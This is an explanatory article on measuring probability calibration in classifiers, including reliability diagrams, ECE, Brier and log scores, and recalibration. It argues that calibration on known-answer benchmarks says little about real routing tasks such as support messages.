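# Why calibration on benchmark problems with known answers is a weak test of probabilities on real classification tasks

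## What is a calibrated probability, and what is a problem with a known answer?

In machine learning, classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with e-mail. Many classifiers also return a probability for each category, and people use these probabilities to decide which cases the software can handle alone. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. If it gives each of a group of cases a 70% probability of belonging to a category, about 70% of them should belong to it, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

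A customer has tried for three days to connect an account with Stripe, a payment processor. The connection keeps failing and the customer is losing sales, so they send a support message asking for help as soon as possible. The firm has to route the message to its technical, billing or sales team. An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces the probabilities that Jev, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returned for this message: 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. These probabilities have to sum to 1 across the listed teams, even if the message belongs with a team that isn't listed, such as partnerships.

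Calibration research calls the probability of the selected answer, here 0.84, the confidence. Jev's response also has a separate field named "confidence", which is 0.596 for this message. The two numbers cannot both be the chance that "technical" is right, so anyone who checks Jev's calibration first has to decide which one to check.

### The definition

Reduce the message to a yes/no question: does it belong to the technical team? Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let p̂ be the probability that the model returns. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the usual definition. A model is calibrated if, for every value p,

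P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases for which it returns a probability p, the share with Y = 1 is p. In Molas's e-mail example, about 70% of the messages given a spam probability of 0.7 should be spam.

The condition after the vertical bar defines a group of cases, so no single message can confirm or refute a probability of 0.84. The Stripe message either belongs to the technical team or it doesn't. A frequency exists only in a collection, and the contents of that collection depend on who selected the cases or which customers supplied them. Molas concludes that calibration is a property of the data distribution as well as of the model. Two companies can define spam the same way and receive very different mail, while the model returns the same probability to both for the same text.

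An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 technical and 1,000 billing messages in a month, and the model returns 0.8 for "technical" on 400 of the technical messages and 100 of the billing ones. Of those 500 messages, 80% are technical, so the model's output is calibrated. A second firm uses the same model and the same definitions, and its technical and billing messages read just like the first firm's, but it receives 500 technical messages and 1,500 billing ones. There the model returns 0.8 on 200 technical and 150 billing messages, and only 57% of those are technical. The model is overconfident at the second firm (its stated confidence is above the rate at which it is right) because the base rate, meaning the share of all messages that are technical, is 25% instead of 50%.

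Probabilities can be calibrated without being useful. If 30% of a firm's messages are technical, a program that returns 0.3 for every message is perfectly calibrated, but its output can't help route them. A classifier can also separate the messages perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example by returning 0.6 for every technical message and 0.4 for every other one.

### The top answer, or every option

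With three teams in place of a yes/no question, the definition comes in versions of different strength. The weakest looks only at the answer that the model selects:

P(selected answer is right | confidence = c) = c

A stronger version applies the yes/no definition to each option separately. Among messages with a billing probability of 0.159, about 16% should be billing messages, and likewise for every other team and every other value. The strongest version requires the frequencies of all the options to match their probabilities among messages that share the same full list of probabilities. Testers can rarely check this directly, because hardly any two messages share the same list. This is a problem even with three options, and *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) used 77.

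The difference between the versions matters because errors can cancel. Suppose a model answers "technical" with confidence 0.8 on 100 messages and is right on 90 of them, and answers "billing" with confidence 0.8 on another 100 and is right on 70. It is right on 160 of the 200 messages, or 80%, so its top answers are calibrated overall. But it is underconfident when it answers "technical" and overconfident when it answers "billing", and the billing team will receive three times as many misrouted messages as the technical team.

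The version of calibration a firm needs depends on how it uses the probabilities. If it forwards every message with a confidence above 0.8 and cares only about the total number of misrouted messages, calibrated top answers are enough. If it copies the billing team on every message with a billing probability above 0.15, so that no complaint about an overcharge goes unread, it relies on probabilities like the 0.159 in the Stripe example, which a check of top answers doesn't test.

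### Known answers and known chances

To check whether probabilities are calibrated, a tester needs cases where the truth is known. The most convenient are known-answer problems and known-chance problems. A known-answer problem has one agreed, checkable answer, like an exam question or an arithmetic problem. A known-chance problem has a true probability that follows from its wording, such as the roll of a fair die, a draw from an urn of three red and seven blue balls, or a case from data that the tester simulated.

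People confuse known-answer problems with known-chance problems, probably because both have an answer key and because probability puzzles can take either form. "What is the chance of two sixes with two fair dice?", with 1/36 among four options, is a known-answer problem, and the ideal response gives that option a probability of 1. If the question is instead "Will these two dice both show six?", it is a known-chance problem, and the ideal response is a probability of about 0.028.

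Nothing about a problem with a known answer is random. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so a confidence of 0.7 in that answer reflects a limit of the model. A tester can measure whether confidence matches accuracy over a set of questions, for example by checking whether about 70% of the answers given with confidence near 0.7 were right. A model can fail this test badly, but no single question has a true probability of 0.7 to compare with the model's output, so the result applies only to that set of questions. The same model may look calibrated on an ordinary exam and overconfident on a set of trick questions.

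With known-chance problems the tester can judge each output separately. For the urn, the right probability of red is 0.3, and a model that returns 0.45 is off by 0.15 whichever ball comes out. Simulation extends this to classification proper. Let the tester flip a fair coin to choose a class, then draw a measurement x from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for class 1 and on −1 for class 0. By Bayes' rule the true probability of class 1 is

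P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

which is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.73 at x = 0.5. The tester can compare a classifier's output with this curve at every point and generate as many cases as the comparison needs. For a classifier that learned from such data, the test shows whether the learning method recovered the right odds. For a language model that reads about the urn in a prompt, it shows whether the model works out a probability correctly from a full description. In neither case does it reach the situation in which relevant facts are missing and the probability has to reflect how much is missing.

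### Tasks where someone has to decide the label

The Stripe message doesn't come with a known correct label. Connecting an account is a technical matter and Stripe handles payments, so the firm could reasonably have assigned such messages to either team. Y gets its value when someone writes a rule ("failed integrations go to technical") and someone applies it to this message. If the cause turns out to be an unpaid invoice, the person who closes the ticket may label it differently from the person who opened it. Unlike the urn problem, the message also doesn't contain the information needed to calculate a probability, and the firm can only estimate the mix of messages that will arrive next month.

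Category descriptions also leave some cases undecided. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, builds a request that grades how specific a sponsorship inquiry is. The lowest of three levels is a generic template with no reference to the site, and the highest is a concrete ask that names a timeframe or a product. In the sample inquiry, a seller of database hosting offers to sponsor "the newsletter" in October. This fits the top level because it names a product and a month, but it also fits the bottom level because it could have been sent unchanged to a hundred other newsletters. The sample response, with numbers Copes made up to show the format, gives the top level a probability of 0.9 and the bottom level 0. Someone has to decide which level is correct before anyone can check whether 0.9 is calibrated.

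Some questions have no correct answer until someone defines their terms. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) had Jev score every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the yes/no question "Good city?". Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. Each score was a number between 0 and 1, like a probability of spam, but calibration does not apply to these scores until someone says what makes a city good.

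Most business tasks lie somewhere between that question and an exam. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation advises users to ask one specific, well-scoped question at a time, which a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split up anything broader. Following this advice makes a task somewhat more like an exam, but users still have to decide which answers are correct.

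### Recalibration

If a classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated on some population, its user can often recalibrate them without retraining the classifier. Recalibration means fitting a small correction to the probabilities using labelled cases. These are preferably cases that were not used in training, because a classifier tends to look better on its training data than it is.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for a neural network. The network computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each option k and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T before that last step:

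p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T above 1 pulls them closer together, and T below 1 pushes them apart. The user picks the T that makes the held-out labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of −ln p over the correct options. A user who sees only the probabilities can raise each of them to the power 1/T and divide by the total of the results. With T = 2, the Stripe message's 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 become about 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. The order of the options stays the same, so the selected answers and the accuracy do too. Islam cut Jev's calibration error by a third with a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages.

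Platt scaling has two parameters. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, a type of classifier that returns a signed score instead of a probability. It fits a logistic regression of the labels on the score s:

P(Y = 1 | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

If the classifier already returns a probability p, its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), can serve as s. Then a = 1 and b = 0 leave the probability unchanged, a below 1 moves it towards one half, and b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. To avoid overfitting to a few labels, Platt also replaced the regression targets of 1 and 0 with (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) for positive cases and 1/(N₀ + 2) for negative ones, where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. For a yes/no question, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0 and a equal to 1/T.

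Temperature scaling has no b, and this can matter a good deal. At the second firm in the invented example, where an output of 0.8 should be 0.57, Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln 3 corrects the probabilities exactly, because the odds of a technical message are a third of what they were at the first firm. A temperature of about 4.8 would also lower 0.8 to 0.57, but it would raise an output of 0.2 to 0.43, when the right figure is about 0.08 (assuming that 0.2 was calibrated at the first firm). Temperature scaling can only make probabilities more or less extreme, and these were all too high. Neither method can correct a probability that the software has rounded to exactly zero, because zero has no finite log-odds to adjust.

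Both methods assume the labels are correct and adjust the model for the population the labels came from. For example, a temperature fitted on exam questions corrects the model for exam questions, but may not correct it for other tasks.

### Decision models

Developers have been able to buy this kind of classification ready-made since September 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Willison prefers this name to TypeSafe's own term, "System One model". Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced the first of these models, Jev, on 14 September and described its probabilities as calibrated. Jev takes a "state", which can be a text or a set of named fields, and answers three types of question about it. For a yes/no question it returns one number between 0 and 1, for a choice among options it returns a probability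 for each option, and for a score on a written scale it returns a position and a probability for each level. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, reported that OpenAI released its Decisions API on 6 October. It handles the same three question types and accepts images as well as text. When asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the service runs on the company's GPT-6 Luna model and became generally available on 22 October. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, introduce the category with a case much like the Stripe message, in which a company has charged a customer twice and a system has to work out which team should respond, how urgent the matter is and whether the customer wants a refund.

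Molas finds these models appealing because they give reasonable results on almost any classification problem before the user has collected any data. That lack of data also makes their probabilities hard to judge. A firm that connects a decision model to its support inbox has no labelled messages of its own on the first day, so it can't compare the probabilities with outcomes or fit a temperature. Any evidence of calibration must come from other problems, and it is easiest to produce for exams, dice and simulations. If a model is well calibrated on those, how much can the firm infer about the 0.84 on the Stripe message?

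## How is calibration measured?

Suppose a model has routed 100 support messages to one of three teams, and the firm's staff have since identified the correct team for each. The model gave 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 46 of these were right. It gave 30 answers a confidence of 0.75, and 18 were right. It gave the remaining 20 a confidence of 0.55, and 9 were right. In all, it was right on 73 of the 100 messages. A real model would return many more than three confidence values, but using three keeps the arithmetic short.

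### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often a model was right against how confident it was. To draw one, a tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and sorts the predictions into them by confidence. Each bin then becomes a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. With ten bins, the 100 messages fill three of them:

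| Bin | Messages | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the share of right answers equals the confidence. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. All three points here lie below it, so the model was overconfident at all three confidence levels. For a yes/no question, the tester can put the probability of "yes" on the horizontal axis and the share of cases where the answer was "yes" on the vertical axis.

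The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) includes a histogram of the confidences above each of its first diagrams. In the example, the lowest point represents only 20 messages, and two more right answers would have put it exactly on the diagonal.

Weather forecasters made this kind of comparison long before machine learning researchers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but after only 50% of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which is now called recalibration.

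### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. For the 100 messages this gives

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.08

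so the model's confidence was off by 8 percentage points on average. That would not have been unusual among the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on standard sets of images and documents, where the ECE was typically between 4% and 10% before any recalibration. They also reported the largest gap in any bin, the maximum calibration error, for uses in which a single badly calibrated range could do serious harm. In the example it is 0.15.

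### The Brier score and the log score

The ECE compares groups of predictions with frequencies. A scoring rule instead gives each prediction a penalty that depends on what happened, and then averages the penalties. The Brier score uses the squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

In the example, p is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer at 0.95 and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. The squared errors add up to 3.725 for the 50 answers at 0.95, 7.875 for the 30 at 0.75 and 5.15 for the 20 at 0.55. The total is 16.75, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1675. Lower scores are better.

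Brier's own version adds up the squared differences over all the options, not only the selected one, so it runs from 0 to 2. For a yes/no question, it is twice the figure most people now report. Jev's probabilities for the Stripe message score 0.160² + 0.159² + 0.001², or about 0.05, if the message belongs to the technical team, and about 1.41 if it belongs to billing.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Scores with this property are called proper, and for a yes/no event the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q, and states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

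q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster who believes 0.7, for example, expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.5 and 0.30 for saying 1.

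Squaring the difference between the forecast p and the outcome makes it best for forecasters to report the probability q that they believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q). For any q above one half, this falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believed 0.7 would do best to report 1.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A right answer at 0.95 scores −ln 0.95 = 0.05, and a wrong one scores −ln 0.05 = 3.00. The average over the 100 messages is 0.503. This score is also proper, because the expected penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has zero derivative with respect to p at p = q. Temperature scaling minimises this score.

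The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. When the probability given to a wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while the log penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. If something happens that was given a probability of exactly zero, the log penalty is infinite. One output like the Decisions API's 0.0 for mammals, on a picture that did contain a mammal, would make the average infinite too. Testers usually replace zeros with a small positive number, but the number they choose affects the result.

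Neither score necessarily improves when accuracy does. Guo and colleagues tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by the log score.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.1675 mixes several things together. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated them into three terms. The split follows from the algebra in the proof above. Take all the predictions that share a stated probability p, and let f be the share of them that were right. Their average penalty is

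(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

For the 30 messages at 0.75, this is 0.0225 + 0.24 = 0.2625. The first term is the squared gap on the reliability diagram. The second would remain even if the model had stated the right frequency.

Let f̄ be the share of right answers over the whole sample, here 0.73. The average of f(1 − f) over the groups equals f̄(1 − f̄) minus the average of (f − f̄)². Putting the pieces together gives

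Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/n)(f_k − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄)

0.1675 = 0.0092 − 0.0388 + 0.1971

The calibration error, 0.0092, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a higher value means a less reliable forecast. The resolution, 0.0388, measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the overall rate, and higher is better. The uncertainty, 0.1971, depends only on the overall rate. When there are more than a few distinct probabilities, testers have to bin similar ones, and the three terms then add up only approximately.

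*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) explains the terms more intuitively, as differences between the scores of three forecasts. The model's own confidences score 0.1675. Replacing each with the frequency observed in its group (0.92, 0.60 or 0.45) would lower the score to 0.1583, and this improvement of 0.0092 is the calibration error. Stating 0.73 for every message would score 0.1971, and the resolution is the difference between that score and 0.1583. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that other proper scores split in the same way. For the log score of 0.503, the terms are a calibration error of 0.024, a resolution of 0.104 and an uncertainty of 0.583.

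The split also shows why a program that always states the base rate is calibrated but useless. Suppose a second model selects the same answers as the first but gives each one a confidence of 0.73. Its calibration error and ECE are both zero, which is better than the first model, but its resolution is also zero. The firm can automatically forward the first model's 50 most confident answers and expect about four mistakes, but it can't use the second model's confidences to choose which 50 to forward. The Brier score correctly ranks the first model (0.1675) ahead of the second (0.1971).

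Brier made the same comparison with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the original scale, the forecaster scored 0.19, and forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. If 1% of the posts on a website break its rules, a program that returns 0.01 for every post has a Brier score of 0.0099. This looks far better than the 0.1675 for the 100 messages, but the program can't tell which posts break the rules. One remedy is to report the percentage improvement over always stating the base rate. This is 1 − 0.1675/0.1971, or 15%, for the 100 messages and zero for the program that returns 0.01.

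### Calibration slope and intercept

The ECE also doesn't tell a tester what kind of correction a model needs. For that it helps to fit a curve to the diagram. The usual one is a straight line on the log-odds scale, in which r is the frequency that goes with a stated probability p:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

This is the Platt scaling formula, fitted here on the test cases to describe the error. The coefficient a is the calibration slope and b is the calibration intercept. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

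A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, events that the model gives a probability of 0.9 happen 75% of the time, and events at 0.1 happen 25% of the time. On the diagram, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and lies above it on the left and below it on the right. A temperature of 2 would correct this exactly. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough. With a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0, events at 0.7 happen 84% of the time and events at 0.3 happen 16% of the time, so the curve is S-shaped and steeper than the diagonal in the middle.

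The intercept moves the whole curve up or down. In the earlier example of two firms that use the same model on different mail, the second firm's curve has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −ln 3 (about −1.10), so it lies below the diagonal everywhere.

For the 100 messages, the fitted slope is 0.98 and the intercept is −0.53. The slope alone would suggest a well-calibrated model, but the negative intercept indicates overconfidence. These estimates are rough, and the slope's standard error of about 0.24 means the data can't rule out a slope of 0.6. Holding the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept gives −0.56 with a standard error of 0.25, which is better evidence that the confidences were too high overall. A slope and an intercept also can't describe every shape of miscalibration, so the fitted line can be close to the diagonal even if a model is overconfident in the middle of its range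 and underconfident on both sides of it.

### Where the ECE misleads

The ECE, the most widely reported of these measures, depends on the tester's choice of bins. In the example, however, the ECE is still 0.08 with only two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Every prediction falls into the upper bin, where the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.73. The ECE stays the same because confidence exceeds accuracy in all three original bins, so no gaps cancel when the bins are merged.

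Suppose 14 of the 20 messages at 0.55 had been classified correctly instead of 9. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.09, of which 0.06 comes from overconfidence and 0.03 from underconfidence. With two bins, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.03, because the underconfidence at 0.55 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

Cancellation within bins can hide almost any amount of error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that for any fixed set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, because the model's probabilities are too low for half of each bin and too high for the other half. They also proved that the binned error never exceeds the true error, so dividing the bins more finely can only bring the two closer, given enough data. They then recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and measured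 its error on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

Adding more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes each bin's frequency noisier. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies both this sampling error in the averages and the problem that a bin conceals opposite errors. No choice of bins avoids both problems, and Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no other method does either unless the tester makes assumptions about the shape of the curve.

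A larger sample does not always make an estimate of calibration error more accurate. Suppose a model returns probabilities with many decimal places, all very close to 0.5, and no value ever occurs twice. If every outcome is a coin flip, the model is calibrated. But the later decimal places might instead determine each outcome, in a pattern so irregular that the results look like coin flips. The true frequency at each value would then be 0 or 1, and the mean squared calibration error would be 0.25. Samples from the two cases look the same, so any method gives the same average estimate for both. Since the true errors are 0 and 0.25, that estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in at least one case, however large the sample is.

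Real calibration curves are probably much smoother than this, which is why calibration can be measured. But taking a small ECE as evidence of good calibration always depends partly on assuming that the curve is smooth.

Published values of expected calibration error (ECE) are hard to compare because papers bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models' forecasts of real events, uses ten. It also bins the probability of "yes" instead of the confidence in the selected answer, so a forecast of 0.1 is binned as 0.1 instead of as 0.9 confidence in "no". *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the number of bins based on the data.

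### Looking only at the top answer

The usual form of ECE checks only the probability of the answer the model selects, so it tests only the weakest of the definitions given earlier. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The patient and the doctor need both probabilities to be right.

The alternative is to calculate a gap for each option separately and average over the options. Kumar and colleagues call the squared version of this the marginal calibration error. The choice of measure can change which correction looks best. For example, they cite two studies in which temperature scaling did better than a more flexible method on top answers but worse when each option was measured separately.

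When there are many options, averaging over them can hide errors on individual ones. Islam's test of Jev on banking messages had 77 options. If a model overstates the probability of one option by 0.10 on average, understates another by 0.10 and gets the rest right, the average gap across all 77 is only 0.0026. A tester who cares about particular options, such as complaints about fraud, has to look at the diagrams for those options.

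### Error that comes from the sample

Even a perfectly calibrated model will almost never have an ECE of zero. The observed frequency in each bin differs a little from the true one by chance, and the ECE counts every difference as positive, so they can't cancel across bins.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence near 0.8, and a tester divides them into 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. Each bin holds about 67 predictions. The standard deviation of the share of right answers in a bin is

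√(0.8 × 0.2 / 67) ≈ 0.049

The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in each bin, and therefore the expected ECE, is about 0.039. The tester would report an error of about 4 percentage points for a perfectly calibrated model. With 10,000 predictions, the expected ECE would fall to about 0.012, since halving it takes four times as much data. Using fewer bins also reduces it, but lets more errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin.

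By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated model that returned the same confidences on the 100 messages would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so much of the observed ECE of 0.08 could be due to chance.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias under realistic conditions. They fitted simple curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and simulated data from the curves, so that they knew the true calibration error. The bias grew as the true error shrank and was largest for a perfectly calibrated model. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, because image classifiers are very confident about most images, so nearly all of them fall in the top bin when bins have equal width.

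Relying on the standard ECE can lead a tester to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose among three methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers.

### Better estimators

One remedy is to estimate the chance component and subtract it. Meteorologists developed a debiased estimator that does this for the squared calibration error, the first term in Murphy's split, and Kumar and colleagues brought it into machine learning. It subtracts f(1 − f)/(n_k − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. For the 100 messages, the weighted corrections total 0.0058, which lowers the calibration error from 0.0092 to 0.0034. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins with the debiased estimator,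 and in proportion to the number of bins with the plain one.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, a rule for choosing the bins. It starts with two bins of equal size and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. The idea is that a sensible model's accuracy shouldn't fall as its confidence rises, so a dip probably comes from noise. ECE-sweep agreed with their best estimate in seven of the ten choices among recalibration methods. The debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models, and both did consistently better than the standard ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses ECE-sweep for its language models.

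Other methods don't use bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran's *Smooth ECE* (2024) averages over neighbouring predictions, giving closer ones more weight, and sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically. It produces a smooth reliability diagram as well as a number. Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by stated probability and multiply each error, y − p, by the next one in the list. If the model is calibrated, the products average about zero because neighbouring errors are unrelated. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive on average. The expected value of their measure never exceeds the true squared error and approaches it as the sample grows.

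Calibration error is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would improve a model's score, which is also how Siegert reads it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this amount by fitting a recalibration on part of the test data and measuring the improvement on the rest. A poor fit can only make the measured improvement smaller, so on average the method understates the error.

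They compared V-ECE with other estimators on the outputs of 176 yes/no classifiers. To know the true error, they replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from probabilities that a separate model had learned from the real outcomes, in effect turning real tasks into problems with known probabilities. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. For the average absolute gap, though, the default V-ECE was no more accurate than the ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, and the median true error was only 0.012. V-ECE's advantage was much clearer with more than two classes, where ordinary binning fails.

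A tester can also leave the ECE unchanged and show the chance component on the diagram. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) proposes consistency bars, which show where each point would probably fall if the model were calibrated. For the 100 messages, a calibrated model would have between 44 and 50 right answers out of 50 at 0.95 in about 95% of samples. The corresponding ranges are 18 to 27 out of 30 at 0.75, and 7 to 15 out of 20 at 0.55. The observed counts of 46, 18 and 9 all lie within these ranges, although 18 is the lowest count in its range. Each point, taken separately, is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

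Taken together, the bars are less consistent with calibration. The confidences add up to 81 expected right answers, but the model got 73, which is 2.2 standard deviations too few. A calibrated model would fall that far short in roughly one sample in fifty. A tester could therefore miss the overconfidence by looking only at the separate bars, or overstate it by looking only at the ECE. Software increasingly shows this uncertainty by default. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrated deep learning, mentions Calzone, a Python package that draws reliability diagrams with error bars.

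### What the sample determines

All these calculations use only a list of stated probabilities and a list of outcomes. If the 100 predictions had been answers to exam questions, with the same confidences and the same numbers right, the ECE would still be 0.08 and the Brier score 0.1675. Neither number depends on what the questions were, who chose them or whether the next hundred will be similar. The calculations also use whatever outcomes the tester supplies, which is a separate problem when people disagree about the right label.

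More data and better estimators reduce sampling error, but they don't widen the population that the sample represents. The first of the two firms in the earlier example could check a million outputs of 0.8, and its result would still be wrong for the second firm's mail. Guo and colleagues state that their corrections apply only if the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A firm that relies on an ECE from someone else's test assumes that its own messages come from the same distribution as the test data.

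## Why would well-defined problems be the easiest test case?

A sceptical firm might reason that exam questions, puzzles and games of chance are the easiest test of a decision model, so a model whose probabilities are wrong on them is probably wrong on support messages too. By the same reasoning, the firm learns little if the model passes. The evidence so far supports this second claim better than the first.

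"Easiest" refers to how well the question is defined. A mathematics olympiad problem has one correct answer that follows from its text, although most people can't find it. A model that solves only 20% of such problems can still be calibrated on them if it gives its answers a confidence of 0.2. By contrast, an employee can sort most support messages in seconds, but it may be hard to say what share of those decisions is right, because the firm never decided what counts as right.

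### What a real task lacks

An exam writer makes sure that exactly one of the listed options is correct. In a routing task, a message may fit none of the listed teams, or more than one. Suppose 5% of the messages fit none of the teams, and the model is as confident about these as about the rest. Answers at 0.9 that would otherwise be right 90% of the time are then right only 85.5% of the time. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option allows for overlap, but a model that answers each question in isolation, as Jev does, can't take into account how many options usually apply. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives the example of 28 emotions, of which usually only one or two apply to a text.

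An exam also has one agreed answer key, whereas a firm's labels come from people who may disagree or make mistakes. *JevBench* (2026), a test suite for decision models, notes that labels are often noisy. Its tests don't need labels because they check whether a model's outputs for related questions are consistent. This is useful but doesn't show how often the model is right.

A well-defined problem contains all the information needed to solve it, even when the outcome is unknown. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models on 96 cases with known chances, including a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the player picks a door. A host who knows where the prize is then opens an empty door that the player didn't pick. The prize is behind the player's door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3.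 If the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal no prize, both probabilities would be 1/2. The player sees the same thing in both cases, so the right answer depends on the host's rule, which the puzzle states.

Support messages have no such rule. If a customer doesn't mention an error code, there may not have been one, or the customer may not have thought it mattered. The right probability for "technical" depends on how often each of these happens, and we can't tell that from the message.

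The test's author also chooses how often each answer is correct and how many of the questions are tricky. Zhu and colleagues wrote 16 cases for each of six categories. After temperature scaling, their largest model had a calibration error of 0.089 over all 96 cases, but this ranged from 0.049 on puzzles like the three doors to 0.210 on everyday evidence, so a different mix would have given a different overall error. The error was largest in the category that sounds most like ordinary work, which fits the sceptic's argument, but 16 cases are few, and Jev's results don't show the same pattern. At a firm, the customers determine the mix, which can change every month.

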